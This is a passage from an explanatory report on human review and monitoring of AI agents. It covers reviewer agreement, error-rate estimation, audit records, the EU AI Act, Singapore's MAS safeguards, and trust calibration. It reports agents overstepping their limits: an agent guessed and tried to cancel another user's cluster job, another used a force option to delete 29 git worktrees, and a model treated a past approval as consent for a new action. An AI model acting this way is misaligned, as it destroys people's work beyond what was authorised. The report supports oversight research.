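Even with a clear rubric, people overlook things, and a second reviewer can catch some of these mistakes. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the second reviewer judges the run before seeing the annotator's work, then compares their own judgment with the annotator's. If they saw the annotator's verdict first, they might only check whether it was defensible.

When two reviewers disagree, they can discuss the case or ask someone else to decide. The three experts for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) marked the cases they were unsure of and discussed them until they all agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) used a similar process and added a final round in which annotators checked some of one another's labels. Before discussion, its annotators' labels for the decisive step had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64, and afterwards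 the annotators agreed unanimously. The alpha is the better guide to how reliable a single reviewer is, because the unanimity came from discussion.

Reviewers who discuss only the cases they were unsure about will miss those where one of them was confident but wrong. In *Repair or Resample?*, a fourth annotator examined every trace, including those the other three agreed on, and wrote the final diagnosis.

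| Independent diagnoses | Cases | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| All three the same | 210 | 187 kept, 23 changed |
| Two against one | 214 | 124 with the majority, 48 with the minority, 42 new |
| All different | 112 | 77 matched one of the three, 35 new |

The adjudicator's diagnosis differed from the majority vote in 113 of the 424 cases that had a majority (27%). Some of these differences are small, because a diagnosis has four parts and a change to any one of them counts. The adjudicator also added 123 category labels that none of the three annotators had chosen, 86 of them for repeated or stalled progress. Much of the adjudicator's work was therefore deciding what one vague category meant. Since only one person adjudicated, these figures don't show whether another adjudicator would have made the same changes.

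### Why agreement does not prove accuracy

Two reviewers who each miss 30% of faults will both miss the same 9% (0.3 × 0.3) only if their misses are independent. Some faults are usually harder for everyone. Suppose that a quarter of the faults are subtle and each reviewer misses 90% of them, but only 10% of the others. Each reviewer still misses 30% overall, but together they miss 21%. A third reviewer reduces this only to 18%, compared with under 3% if misses were independent.

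In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the check missed were also harder for people to recognise as dangerous, so combining the check with human review helped less than you would expect from their separate catch rates.

Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, show mathematically that when reviewers share a bias, a method that treats their verdicts as independent can assign increasing confidence to a wrong label. In their example, one reviewer prefers an answer because it is longer, and others with the same preference keep confirming the choice.

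A reviewer can check an existing label or provide a new one. If an agent reported the price of aquarium passes, for example, another reviewer could work out the price without seeing the agent's answer. This takes longer than asking whether the answer looks right, but it is more likely to reveal that the agent estimated the price. Reviewers can also leave a case unresolved when further review would not be worthwhile.

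### Known answers, repeat cases and error rates

A team can measure reviewers' accuracy with planted faults and other cases with known answers, which the annotation tool Potato can mix into the ordinary work. A small number of these cases gives only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted faults has an estimated catch rate of 70%, with a 95% interval of 48% to 85%.

Known-answer cases also need to be hard enough to detect a model's influence on reviewers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes of quotes from community conversations, some with a model's suggestions and some without. They mixed in check questions on which nearly everyone in an earlier group had agreed. People failed 11.6% of these checks, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who did not. Yet the suggestions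 strongly changed the labels people gave to the other quotes. The easy checks showed that people understood the task but did not detect the model's influence.

To check whether a reviewer is consistent, the team can give them the same trace again a few weeks later without mentioning that it is a repeat. If the verdict changes, the reviewer either made a mistake one of the times or has changed standards. If two reviewers each repeat their own verdict and still disagree with each other, a mistake is less likely, and the team should look at the rubric or the reviewers' attitudes to risk. A repeated verdict doesn't rule out a mistake, because a reviewer can make the same one twice or remember the case.

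When several people have reviewed the same cases, a statistical model can estimate their error rates even when the correct answers are unknown. The standard model comes from Dawid and Skene (1979). It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority verdict, and estimates how often each reviewer passes faulty work and fails sound work. It then recalculates the probable answers, giving more weight to the more reliable reviewers, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

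Suppose that 10% of traces are faulty. One reviewer catches 90% of the faulty traces and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. Two weaker reviewers each catch 60% and wrongly fail 20%. If only the strong reviewer fails a trace, the odds that it is faulty are

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.9 / 0.05) × (0.4 / 0.8)² = 0.5,

which is a probability of 33%. If only the two weaker reviewers fail it, the probability is about 10%. A majority vote would pass the first trace and fail the second, although the first is more than three times as likely to be faulty.

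The model assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently, given the true answer. If most of them miss the same kind of fault, the model will treat their answer as correct and lower its accuracy estimate for the one reviewer who noticed the fault. Cases with known answers can reveal this problem if they include that kind of fault.

### Models as drafters and second reviewers

A model can draft labels for a person to correct. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which a model reads ten sample runs, proposes up to three questions, and then answers them for each run in three to five seconds. The user can change any answer, and the tool records whether each answer came from a person or a model.

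Checking a model's draft properly still takes time. *Counsel*'s annotators spent about 20 to 30 minutes on each trace, even though models had already flagged possible errors. A reviewer who accepts the draft without reading the trace saves much more time but will miss any errors the model missed.

Schroeder and colleagues found that a model's suggestions did not save people time. In their main experiment, people took 54 seconds to label each quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although part of the extra time went on rating the suggestions. People who saw suggestions were more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used these labels as the correct answers, the model's measured performance improved significantly. The task was subjective and the models were older, but the same circularity could affect any team that tests an automated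 grader against labels people made from its drafts.

Model judges vary widely in how well they agree with people. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used several model judges, each with a narrow question such as whether the agent followed its plan. Together, these judges found 267 of the 281 errors experts had marked in a benchmark (95%), while a single general judge found at most 154 (55%). These figures don't count false alarms. On average, the judges agreed with people 73% of the time on the same benchmark and 82% on traces from a commercial agent.

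Agreement was much lower in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* by Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), who had a model label nearly a million steps with ten kinds of behaviour. One person also labelled 56 of the steps. Kappa between the person's labels and the model's was 0.30 overall and ranged from −0.16 to 0.43 across the kinds of behaviour. The person labelled 11 steps as planning and 13 as involving memory, while the model labelled 22 as planning and none as involving memory. One person's labels are not enough to establish which were right. But if such differences are systematic, labelling more steps will not average them out.

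Agreement between two models is also weak evidence that either is right, because both may have made the same mistake. Huang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 between two models, but it rests on only 22 answers. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models received the same draft annotations, but their kappa for the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64 across six tasks, so a shared draft doesn't guarantee agreement. Jia and colleagues increased one judge's consistency with itself from an alpha of 0.63 to 0.81 by giving it more detailed scoring rules. However, the software that wrote those rules optimized for more stable scores, which could be consistently wrong.

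It is safer to show people the model's answer only after they have made their own judgement, as in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their speakers. The model still caught some omissions, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian, which people had not marked as a clue to the speaker's diet. This doesn't speed up the first judgement, but it gives the team a second opinion that has not influenced the first. The students for *LongRCA Bench* had more limited help from a model, which summarised each run but did not suggest a root cause. Because a summary can leave out the decisive step, the students had to support their answers with the original trace.

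A team that wants drafts for most of its queue can withhold them from reviewers in a random tenth of cases. If reviewers find more faults in those cases, the drafts are probably causing them to miss faults in the rest.

### Disagreements worth keeping

Some failures have more than one reasonable explanation. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one of the paper's examples, an analyst who expects the agents to search the web first blames a different step from an analyst who considers starting with code acceptable.

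Therefore, In and colleagues keep all the marked steps, with each expert's reason and the action the agent should have taken. They rank the steps by how many experts marked them, so that developers can start with the clearest problems. This ranking is useful when several changes might improve an agent, but it can place a serious fault near the bottom if only one expert noticed it. The experts received no guidance on which strategies were acceptable and did not discuss their answers, so some marks made by only one expert may be slips or differences in interpretation that a clearer rubric would have removed.

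It makes sense to look for those causes first and to keep the disagreements that remain. *LongRCA Bench* excluded 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak support, which is reasonable for a benchmark that needs one correct answer per run. But a team that removed ambiguous cases from its own results would lose the ones its users are most likely to argue about. It could instead publish two pass rates, one counting disputed runs as failures and the other counting them as successes.

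Even when reviewers disagree, someone has to give a single answer to an approval prompt and set a single rule for the agent. Suppose an agent deletes branches from a shared server without asking. Two reviewers agree that the branches were old and recoverable but disagree about whether the agent should have asked. A third reviewer's vote would only add another opinion about acceptable risk. The person responsible for the server should decide what the agent must do next time, and the disagreement over the original case can stay on record.

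## What should the record of a review decision contain?

If a colleague asks in six months why someone let an agent delete a branch from the shared server, the answer will depend on what the team stored. A system log shows the delete command, when it ran and the server's reply. An approval log also shows which account allowed the command. A reasoned decision also contains what the reviewer had on the screen, why they allowed the deletion and any conditions they set.

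System logs are easy to produce but quickly become too long to read. The company with 50 agents each making 20 tool calls an hour would add 1,000 entries every hour. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, logs of this size help people reconstruct an incident but do little to prevent one.

Software often makes it optional to record the reason for a decision. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's toolkit for controlling agents, requires a basic log entry to contain the time, the type of event, the agent, the action and the decision. The reason is optional and blank by default. The basic entry has no separate field for the person who approved the action, though an extended version has an optional one.

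### A record for the branch deletion

In the invented record below, the agent asked to delete 14 branches from the shared server, and the request went to the project's maintainer.

| Field | Entry | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request and exact action | "Clean up old branches"; the delete command, with the name and latest version of all 14 branches | What did the agent ask to do, and what would someone need to restore? |
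| Source of the arguments | The agent chose the server and the pattern | Did the user ask for this, or did the agent infer it? |
| Screen contents | Saved copy of the prompt, listing each branch with its last author and date | Could the reviewer have noticed a problem? |
| Versions | Agent 4.2 and its model; rubric 3, which defines "old" as six months without a change | Which agent did this, and by what standard did the reviewer judge it? |
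| Reason for escalation | Rule 7: deletion on a shared server | Why did a person see this case? |
| Reviewer and authority | Tom Barlow, project maintainer, who may approve deletions in this project | Who decided, and did they have the right to? |
| Times | Requested 14:02, opened 14:09, decided 14:12 | How long did the request wait, and how long was it open? |
| Decision | Allow 11 deletions, refuse 3 | What did the reviewer permit? |
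| Reason | Three branches changed last month; the other 11 are old and have no open pull requests | What did the reviewer check and believe? |
| Conditions | Keep copies for 90 days; approval covers these 11 branches only and expires at 15:00 | Did the agent stay within the permission? |
| Later outcome | Eight days later, an author asked for one branch back and Barlow restored it | Did the decision cause harm, and did anyone repair it? |

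The record needs the branch names because the agent's pattern might match different branches the next day. It also needs the contents of any script, because the command that starts a script doesn't show an investigator what the script would do. Anthropic's automated check looks at both the command and what the script would do for the same reason.

The source of the arguments matters when an agent fills a gap in the request. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have been someone else's. A reviewer who saw only a valid job number would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had guessed.

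The team has to save what is on the reviewer's screen at the time of the decision. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, on a discussion forum run by the European Commission, Phiri (2026) describes a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Phiri asks whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the clinician saw, which model version produced the recommendation, and whether intervention was possible. Royce Priem replies that nobody can reconstruct the screen or the chance to intervene unless they were recorded at the time. The discussion is not official guidance, but Priem's point also applies to the branches. If the team loads the old request into a newer version of its review tool, the tool may display a warning that Barlow never saw.

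Conditions keep an approval from becoming a general permission. In some of the cases where Anthropic's check missed a dangerous action, the model had treated the user's approval of a similar action as consent for the new one. Barlow's approval covers 11 named branches, so it doesn't authorize the agent to act on any others.

### What a stored click proves

An approval log shows that someone using the reviewer's account gave permission, but not that they examined the request. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 testers approved the dangerous command, and the log entry would be the same for a tester who misunderstood it and one who never read it.

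In Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, a developer describes approving Claude Code's commands without paying attention until the agent deleted work that existed nowhere else. Git, the software that manages worktrees (separate working copies of a project), normally blocks the deletion of one with unsaved changes, but the agent had used an option that overrides this protection. A log that recorded only approvals would not show whether the reviewer had checked the options in each command.

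Several kinds of extra evidence would help:

- Time: nobody can read 14 branch names and dates in two seconds, so an approval that fast strongly suggests that the reviewer didn't check them. Three minutes is weaker evidence of examination, because the reviewer may have been answering the phone.
- Actions: the tool can record whether the reviewer opened the full list or looked at a branch. This shows that the information was in front of them, though they may still have misunderstood it.
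- Specific reasons: if Barlow mentions open pull requests and the prompt did not, he probably looked them up.
- A view recorded in advance: as Mitchell and colleagues point out, asking reviewers for their own view before they see the agent's recommendation leaves a trail for later analysis.
- Planted cases: if Barlow had recently caught most of the known faults in his queue, he was probably paying attention in general, but he could still have rushed this request.

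Only the last kind measures whether the reviewer catches faults, and it covers cases other than the approval being investigated. To assess a single approval, an investigator has to combine several weak signs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logging and human oversight only for high-risk systems, which fall into two main groups. The National Law Review (2026) describes the first, in Annex III of the Act, as stand-alone systems for uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The second, under Annex I, is AI in products that already have safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably be high-risk, but one that tidies a software project normally would not.

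The Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it in their work. The duties in the table come from the legal text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*. Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide to assembling the records, gives the same six-month minimum for Article 19 as Article 26 does.

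| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Make it possible for people to understand, monitor, override and stop the system |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it; keep the logs under its control for at least six months |

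Under Article 12, the logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is on the market and monitor its operation. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act does not specify which data this requires. The exception is for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Their logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Two qualified people must also separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum cases.

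For other high-risk systems, a provider could meet the wording of Article 12 with a system log that contains no reviewer's name or reason. Articles 14 and 26 don't explicitly require a reason either, but they make one useful. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to interpret the system's output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and decide not to use it. If a deployer had to demonstrate this, a sample of decisions stored with the screen contents and reasons would be much better evidence than a thousand records of clicks alone.

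None of these duties applies yet. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reason for the first delay was that technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready. The duties themselves remain, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* has the same wording with the new dates.

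### Singapore's approach to agents in finance

Singapore has a more detailed model for recording what agents do, but it is voluntary. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with banks and technology companies. The framework puts a check between every decision by an agent and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) describes its four parts:

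- A register confirms which agent is proposing the action.
- A controls repository supplies the rules that apply, such as company policies, regulations and the customer's instructions.
- A disposition engine compares the action with those rules and chooses to deny it, escalate it, carry it out automatically or observe it.
- An audit log stores every such decision in a form that allows additions but no changes.

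The action goes through these checks with a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and the evidence for the decision. An agent proposing a supplier payment might give an unpaid invoice as its reason. If the system escalates the payment to a reviewer, the bank should record the reviewer's reason separately, because the reviewer may have approved the payment after checking something else, or without checking the invoice.

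Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) stresses that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS set out its expectations on 7 October 2026 in its guidelines on AI risk management. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, cover AI agents. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that institutions must keep an inventory of their AI systems that includes the people accountable for them.

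The parts of MAS's guidelines on governance and risk assessment take effect in October 2027, and those on controls such as testing and human oversight take effect a year later. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) also reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for AI agents. Until then, banks can refer to general expectations about oversight and a voluntary design for recording each action.

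A bank may want a human checkpoint partly for the record it creates. Wei You Pan of MongoDB argues in The Business Times that a bank may still need a checkpoint for audit or accountability when reviewers rarely intervene, but should be able to explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

### Correcting a record and detecting changes

Suppose Barlow later discovers that one of the 11 branches had changed four months earlier, so it did not count as old under the rubric. If he edits his original reason, an investigator can no longer tell what he believed when he approved the deletion. He should add a new entry that refers to the first and gives the date, the correct information and how he found the mistake. The later outcome should also go in a new entry.

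Some review tools let people overwrite their judgements. Pydantic's *Human Review*, for example, lets them edit the verdict, comment and tags on an agent's run. This is convenient for quality labels, which reviewers may have to revise when a definition changes, but a team that uses the same feature for approvals needs to keep the earlier versions.

A hash chain can reveal whether someone has changed an old entry. A hash is a short code calculated from the entry's contents, and even a small change to the contents produces a different code. In Microsoft's specification, each entry also includes the previous entry's hash. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches its contents. If they also recalculate that hash, it no longer matches the copy in entry 41.

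A person with full control of the log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or remove the newest entries. The organisation can detect this if it regularly copies the latest hash to a place that person can't change. A hash chain still can't show that an entry was true when someone wrote it.

It also protects only the fields that go into the hash. In version 1.0 of Microsoft's specification, the hash leaves out the approver's identity, the policy version, a code for checking the action's arguments, and the times the action was authorised and completed, so someone could replace Barlow's name with a colleague's without breaking the chain. The hash also leaves out the policy decision field. Microsoft plans to add the approver and the other four fields in version 1.1. Until then, a team could copy this information into the entry's general data field, which the hash covers.

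Entries can also go missing. Microsoft's software puts some events in a queue before storing them. The queue holds 1,024 events by default, and when it is full, the software discards the oldest event and adds one to a count of lost events, so that agents don't have to wait for the log. Losing a record of a file search may be acceptable. For a deletion, it would be safer to store the approval first and refuse to run the command if the storage fails, although a fault in the log would then stop the work.

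### Private data and how long to keep it

A trace can contain customers' emails, passwords and whole confidential files, so storing all of it in the record creates a new risk. Pydantic warns that reviewers' comments may contain user data too, and advises against copying sensitive information into them. Barlow needed branch names, authors and dates to make his decision, but not the contents of every file the agent had opened.

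Personal data is awkward to delete from a log that nobody may change. One solution is to store the data separately and put only a reference and a hash in the permanent log. The organisation can then delete the data while keeping the decision and the rest of the chain. But a plain hash of something guessable, such as a phone number, can reveal it, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this, as long as the organisation protects the key and destroys it along with the data.

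How long to keep a record depends on how long the decision's consequences take to appear. The AI Act's six months is a minimum, and Article 26 allows exceptions under other laws, particularly data protection law. Datadog guarantees to keep annotated traces for 90 days, which would be too short on its own for a high-risk system. Keeping everything for years would be hard to justify if most of it concerns harmless file searches. A team could keep the decision and a copy of the reviewer's screen for longer than the full trace, if the copy contains enough to explain the decision.

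### Reviewers' timings as employee data

The times in a decision record show how the queue is working, but also how a named employee works. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Either pattern may mean that reviewers are becoming less attentive, but an experienced reviewer may also have become faster at recognising a safe request.

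Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate performance. Doing so would also make the data less reliable, as happens under Goodhart's law when a measure becomes a target. If managers reward long reviews, people can leave a request open while they do something else, and if managers reward short ones, people will check less.

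A sensible compromise is to report timings for the whole team and use them to adjust workloads or choose cases for a second review. An investigator might still need an individual's times after a serious incident, but a line manager doesn't need them every week. Under the AI Act, an employer that used an AI system to rate reviewers from their timings might be operating a high-risk system, since Annex III covers employment. If so, Article 26 would require the employer to inform the workers and their representatives before using the system.

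### Turning decisions into tests and training data

Developers can turn a refusal into a test for the next version of the agent. Pydantic recommends adding failed runs to a set of repeatable cases. For the branch deletion, a developer would recreate the 14 branches, give the new agent the same request and see what it does. The stored reason helps the developer decide what counts as a pass. Barlow refused three deletions because the branches were recent, so an agent that refused to delete anything from the server would not be doing what he intended.

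The test set will have gaps if reviewers miss harmful actions. Anthropic's 52 real examples of actions that went too far came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The set could not include harmful actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed. The check's 17% miss rate therefore applies to the kinds of mistakes people noticed, and the rate for other mistakes may be higher or lower.

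Careless approvals do more damage as training data. If 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and reviewers refuse 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, and 2.9% of the harmless ones, the records would contain about 31 refusals. Only 3 of these would be for harmful actions, and the other 17 harmful actions would be labelled "approved". A model trained to predict the reviewers' answers would accurately predict that they approve most harmful actions, and more data of the same kind would reinforce that prediction.

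Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should train on approvals only if they audit those approvals against independent measures of oversight quality. A team could have a second reviewer examine a random sample of approvals, or leave out of the training data any approval with no sign that someone looked at the request. Later outcomes can correct some labels, though an action may have no recorded harm only because nobody has investigated it. People whose work appears in a trace may have agreed to its storage but not to its use in training.

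### Should reviewers have to write reasons?

A written reason helps an investigator tell a considered judgement from an oversight. If Barlow writes that all 11 branches are old when one is not, he made a factual mistake. If he writes that a newer branch can be deleted because its author has left the company, he made a choice that others can discuss. Reasons also show when two reviewers interpret a rule differently, and they may protect a reviewer who made a sensible decision that turned out badly.

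A reason is more useful if the reviewer writes it before the action runs, because it can't then draw on what happened later. Mototsugu Shiraki, another contributor to the discussion that Phiri started, warns that people can rewrite a rationale afterwards to fit the outcome, and that a phrase such as "clinical judgment" can justify almost any decision.

The main objection is the extra work. The four reviewers in the queueing example can handle 120 cases an hour at two minutes each, and 100 arrive. If a written reason adds 30 seconds to every case, they can handle only 96, and the queue keeps growing. Reviewers who are falling behind will soon write "looks fine" or paste the same sentence each time. They might also let the agent draft the reason, and the record would then contain a fluent explanation that the reviewer may never have considered. Such text could be worse than a blank field, because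 an investigator may mistake it for evidence.

Requiring reasons for only some decisions avoids most of the delay. If one case in ten needs a reason, the same four reviewers can handle about 117 cases an hour. The best candidates for a required reason are irreversible actions, approvals that overrule an automated warning, and exceptions to a written rule. For routine cases, reviewers could tick the facts they checked, although people can tick boxes without checking anything.

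Stating reasons may also help reviewers stay attentive, but this is untested for reviews of agents' work. The question put to reviewers should be too narrow to answer with a stock phrase. A reviewer can answer "Why did you approve this?" with "looks fine", but "Which of these branches did you check for open pull requests?" requires a branch name that someone can verify.

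## How does review affect trust in agents?

Suppose a bank uses an agent to assess loan applications and has an employee review its decisions. The employee's trust in the agent affects how closely they check its work. Customers never see that work, but they may trust the bank's decisions more because a person reviews them. If the employee trusts the agent too much and stops checking closely, customers will feel just as reassured as before.

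### Measuring a reviewer's trust by what they accept

A reviewer has calibrated trust if they rely on the agent as much as its reliability at the task warrants. The miss rate (the share of faulty work they accept) and the false-alarm rate (the share of sound work they reject) measure this, and both need to be low.

A user who accepts everything from a very reliable agent accepts about the right amount of work overall, but still lets every faulty action through. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes tasks where people decide case by case whether to rely on a system from tasks they hand over completely, such as driving. Answering an approval prompt is a case-by-case decision, but a user who switches the prompts off is trusting the agent with the whole job and needs to know how often it fails and how bad the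 failures are.

Reviewers' stated trust in the agent is much easier to collect than the rates at which they accept faulty runs and refuse sound ones, but it can't replace them. For example, two reviewers, Maya and Leo, might each review 100 runs, ten of them faulty, and both rate their trust at 4 out of 5. Maya accepts two of the faulty runs and refuses five sound ones, while Leo accepts nine of the faulty runs and refuses one sound one. Leo's review provides almost no protection, even though his trust rating is the same as Maya's.

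Stated trust and behaviour also seem to differ in practice. In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 64.9% of code reviewers said they had less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human-written ones, and only 10.9% said they had more. Yet by June 2025, the reviewers on GitHub had come to approve agents' code more often than people's. The two findings don't contradict each other, because the groups were different and a reviewer can start out suspicious and still approve good code.

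*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of an AI system for literature reviews, in which 22 of 63 people said after a short session that they would accept its summaries without further checking. Their answers alone don't show that this trust is misplaced, because skipping checks is reasonable if the summaries rarely contain mistakes.

### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without approval prompts, in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes,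 asks a question or the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets the difference between new and experienced users as a change of strategy as people learn where their attention is useful. New users check each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

The figures are also consistent with users scrutinizing agents less. The share of sessions without prompts doubled, while interruptions rose by only four per 100 turns. The news site The Decoder concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers. When those systems later made mistakes, people who had grown used to relying on them were worse at noticing even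 obvious ones.

Some of the rise in interruptions may come from switching off the prompts, because users can then no longer refuse an action they dislike and have to interrupt instead. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because if nothing else had changed, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and 1% in the others to produce the rise from 5% to 9%, assuming both types of session have the same number of turns. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

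People interrupt agents for many reasons. Anthropic had a model classify 500,000 interruptions, and in 32% of them the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Stopping a slow run therefore counts towards the 9% just as much as stopping a dangerous command.

People may also intervene less because an agent needs less help. This may have happened at Anthropic, where staff interventions fell from an average of 5.4 per session to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

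To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to know which turns contained a fault. In the invented example below, a user interrupts 9 of 100 turns, and 10 of the 100 are faulty.

| | Well-aimed supervision | Loss of scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty turns interrupted | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sound turns interrupted | 2 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
| All interruptions | 9 | 9 |

The user in the right-hand column does no better than someone who interrupts at random. To test this with real users, Anthropic could follow the same people from their first sessions and have independent graders check a sample of interrupted and uninterrupted turns for faults. The graders would also have to note whether each interruption came in time, since stopping an agent after it has deleted the branches achieves little. Comparing tasks of similar difficulty would keep differences in difficulty from distorting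 the results.

### Does taking part in the work calibrate trust?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people learn when to trust an agent by helping to plan a task and watching the agent carry it out. The study had 248 participants and six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. An agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. About half of the participants could edit the plans, and the rest had to use them as written. Within each half, some could correct the agent's actions one by one, while the others received the results automatically.

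Three of the original plans were sound and three were flawed. In the currency task, for example, the agent had to make two exchanges, but its plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one exchange out.

In a study by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, participants said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. The researchers counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted a plan with a lower rating. The average score was about 0.5 in all four groups, whether or not participants could edit the plan. Since half of the original plans were flawed, someone who trusted all of them would also have scored 0.5.

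The published scores can be used to calculate how often the 127 people who could not edit plans trusted each one. The last column covers the 63 of them who also could not correct the agent's actions.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct automatic results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
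| Alarms | Sound | 95% | 95% |
| Flights | Sound | 86% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

Overall, these participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones, so their trust was unrelated to the quality of the plan.

The last column shows a weakness in how the experiment scored trust. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but it usually led to the right result, so the people who trusted it were less mistaken than their scores suggest. The plan for Japan was sound, but the agent then usually chose an itinerary that did not meet the request. Trust did not follow the results closely either, since it was about the same for the currency exchange, which always failed, as for the flights, which almost always succeeded.

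Editing the plans did not make people better at judging them. It made no significant difference to calibration in five of the tasks, and in the alarm task people who could edit were worse calibrated. Editing also made sound plans slightly worse on average, but in the currency exchange task it raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%.

Correcting the agent's actions was more useful. Among people who could not edit the plan for Japan, correcting actions raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%, but it did not significantly improve people's judgement of whether the results were right. In the fully automatic version of the trip task, at least 57% of participants trusted a wrong result.

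People who took part in planning were also less confident in the plans, but no better at telling good ones from bad. The clearer display discussed earlier made people more confident, but it didn't make them more accurate either.

GPT-3.5-turbo is far behind current models, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how often today's agents fail. Participants also earned a small bonus for good plans and correct results but nothing for distrusting a bad plan. They probably trusted bad plans because the plans were tidy and covered most of what the user had asked for. This is still relevant because newer models are better at producing such plans.

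### How outsiders respond to human review

People affected by an automated decision can rarely observe the reviewer, so researchers give them a description of the process and ask what they think of it. None of the studies below involved agents.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) told 267 people about a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected. The descriptions varied in whether a person oversaw the bank's decision-making algorithm, whether the bank explained the decision, and whether the customer could contest it. Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people considered the procedure, and the data were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one. The right to contest the decision had a strong effect on perceived fairness.

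In a later experiment with a different result, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025, *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*) described a city's system for detecting illegal holiday rentals to 223 people. Participants rated the decision-maker as more able and more benevolent when a person made the final decision than when the system was fully automated. They also rated the process as fairer, by about 1.25 points on a scale from −3 to 3. Average benevolence ratings were still negative, at −0.49 with a person and −1.68 without.

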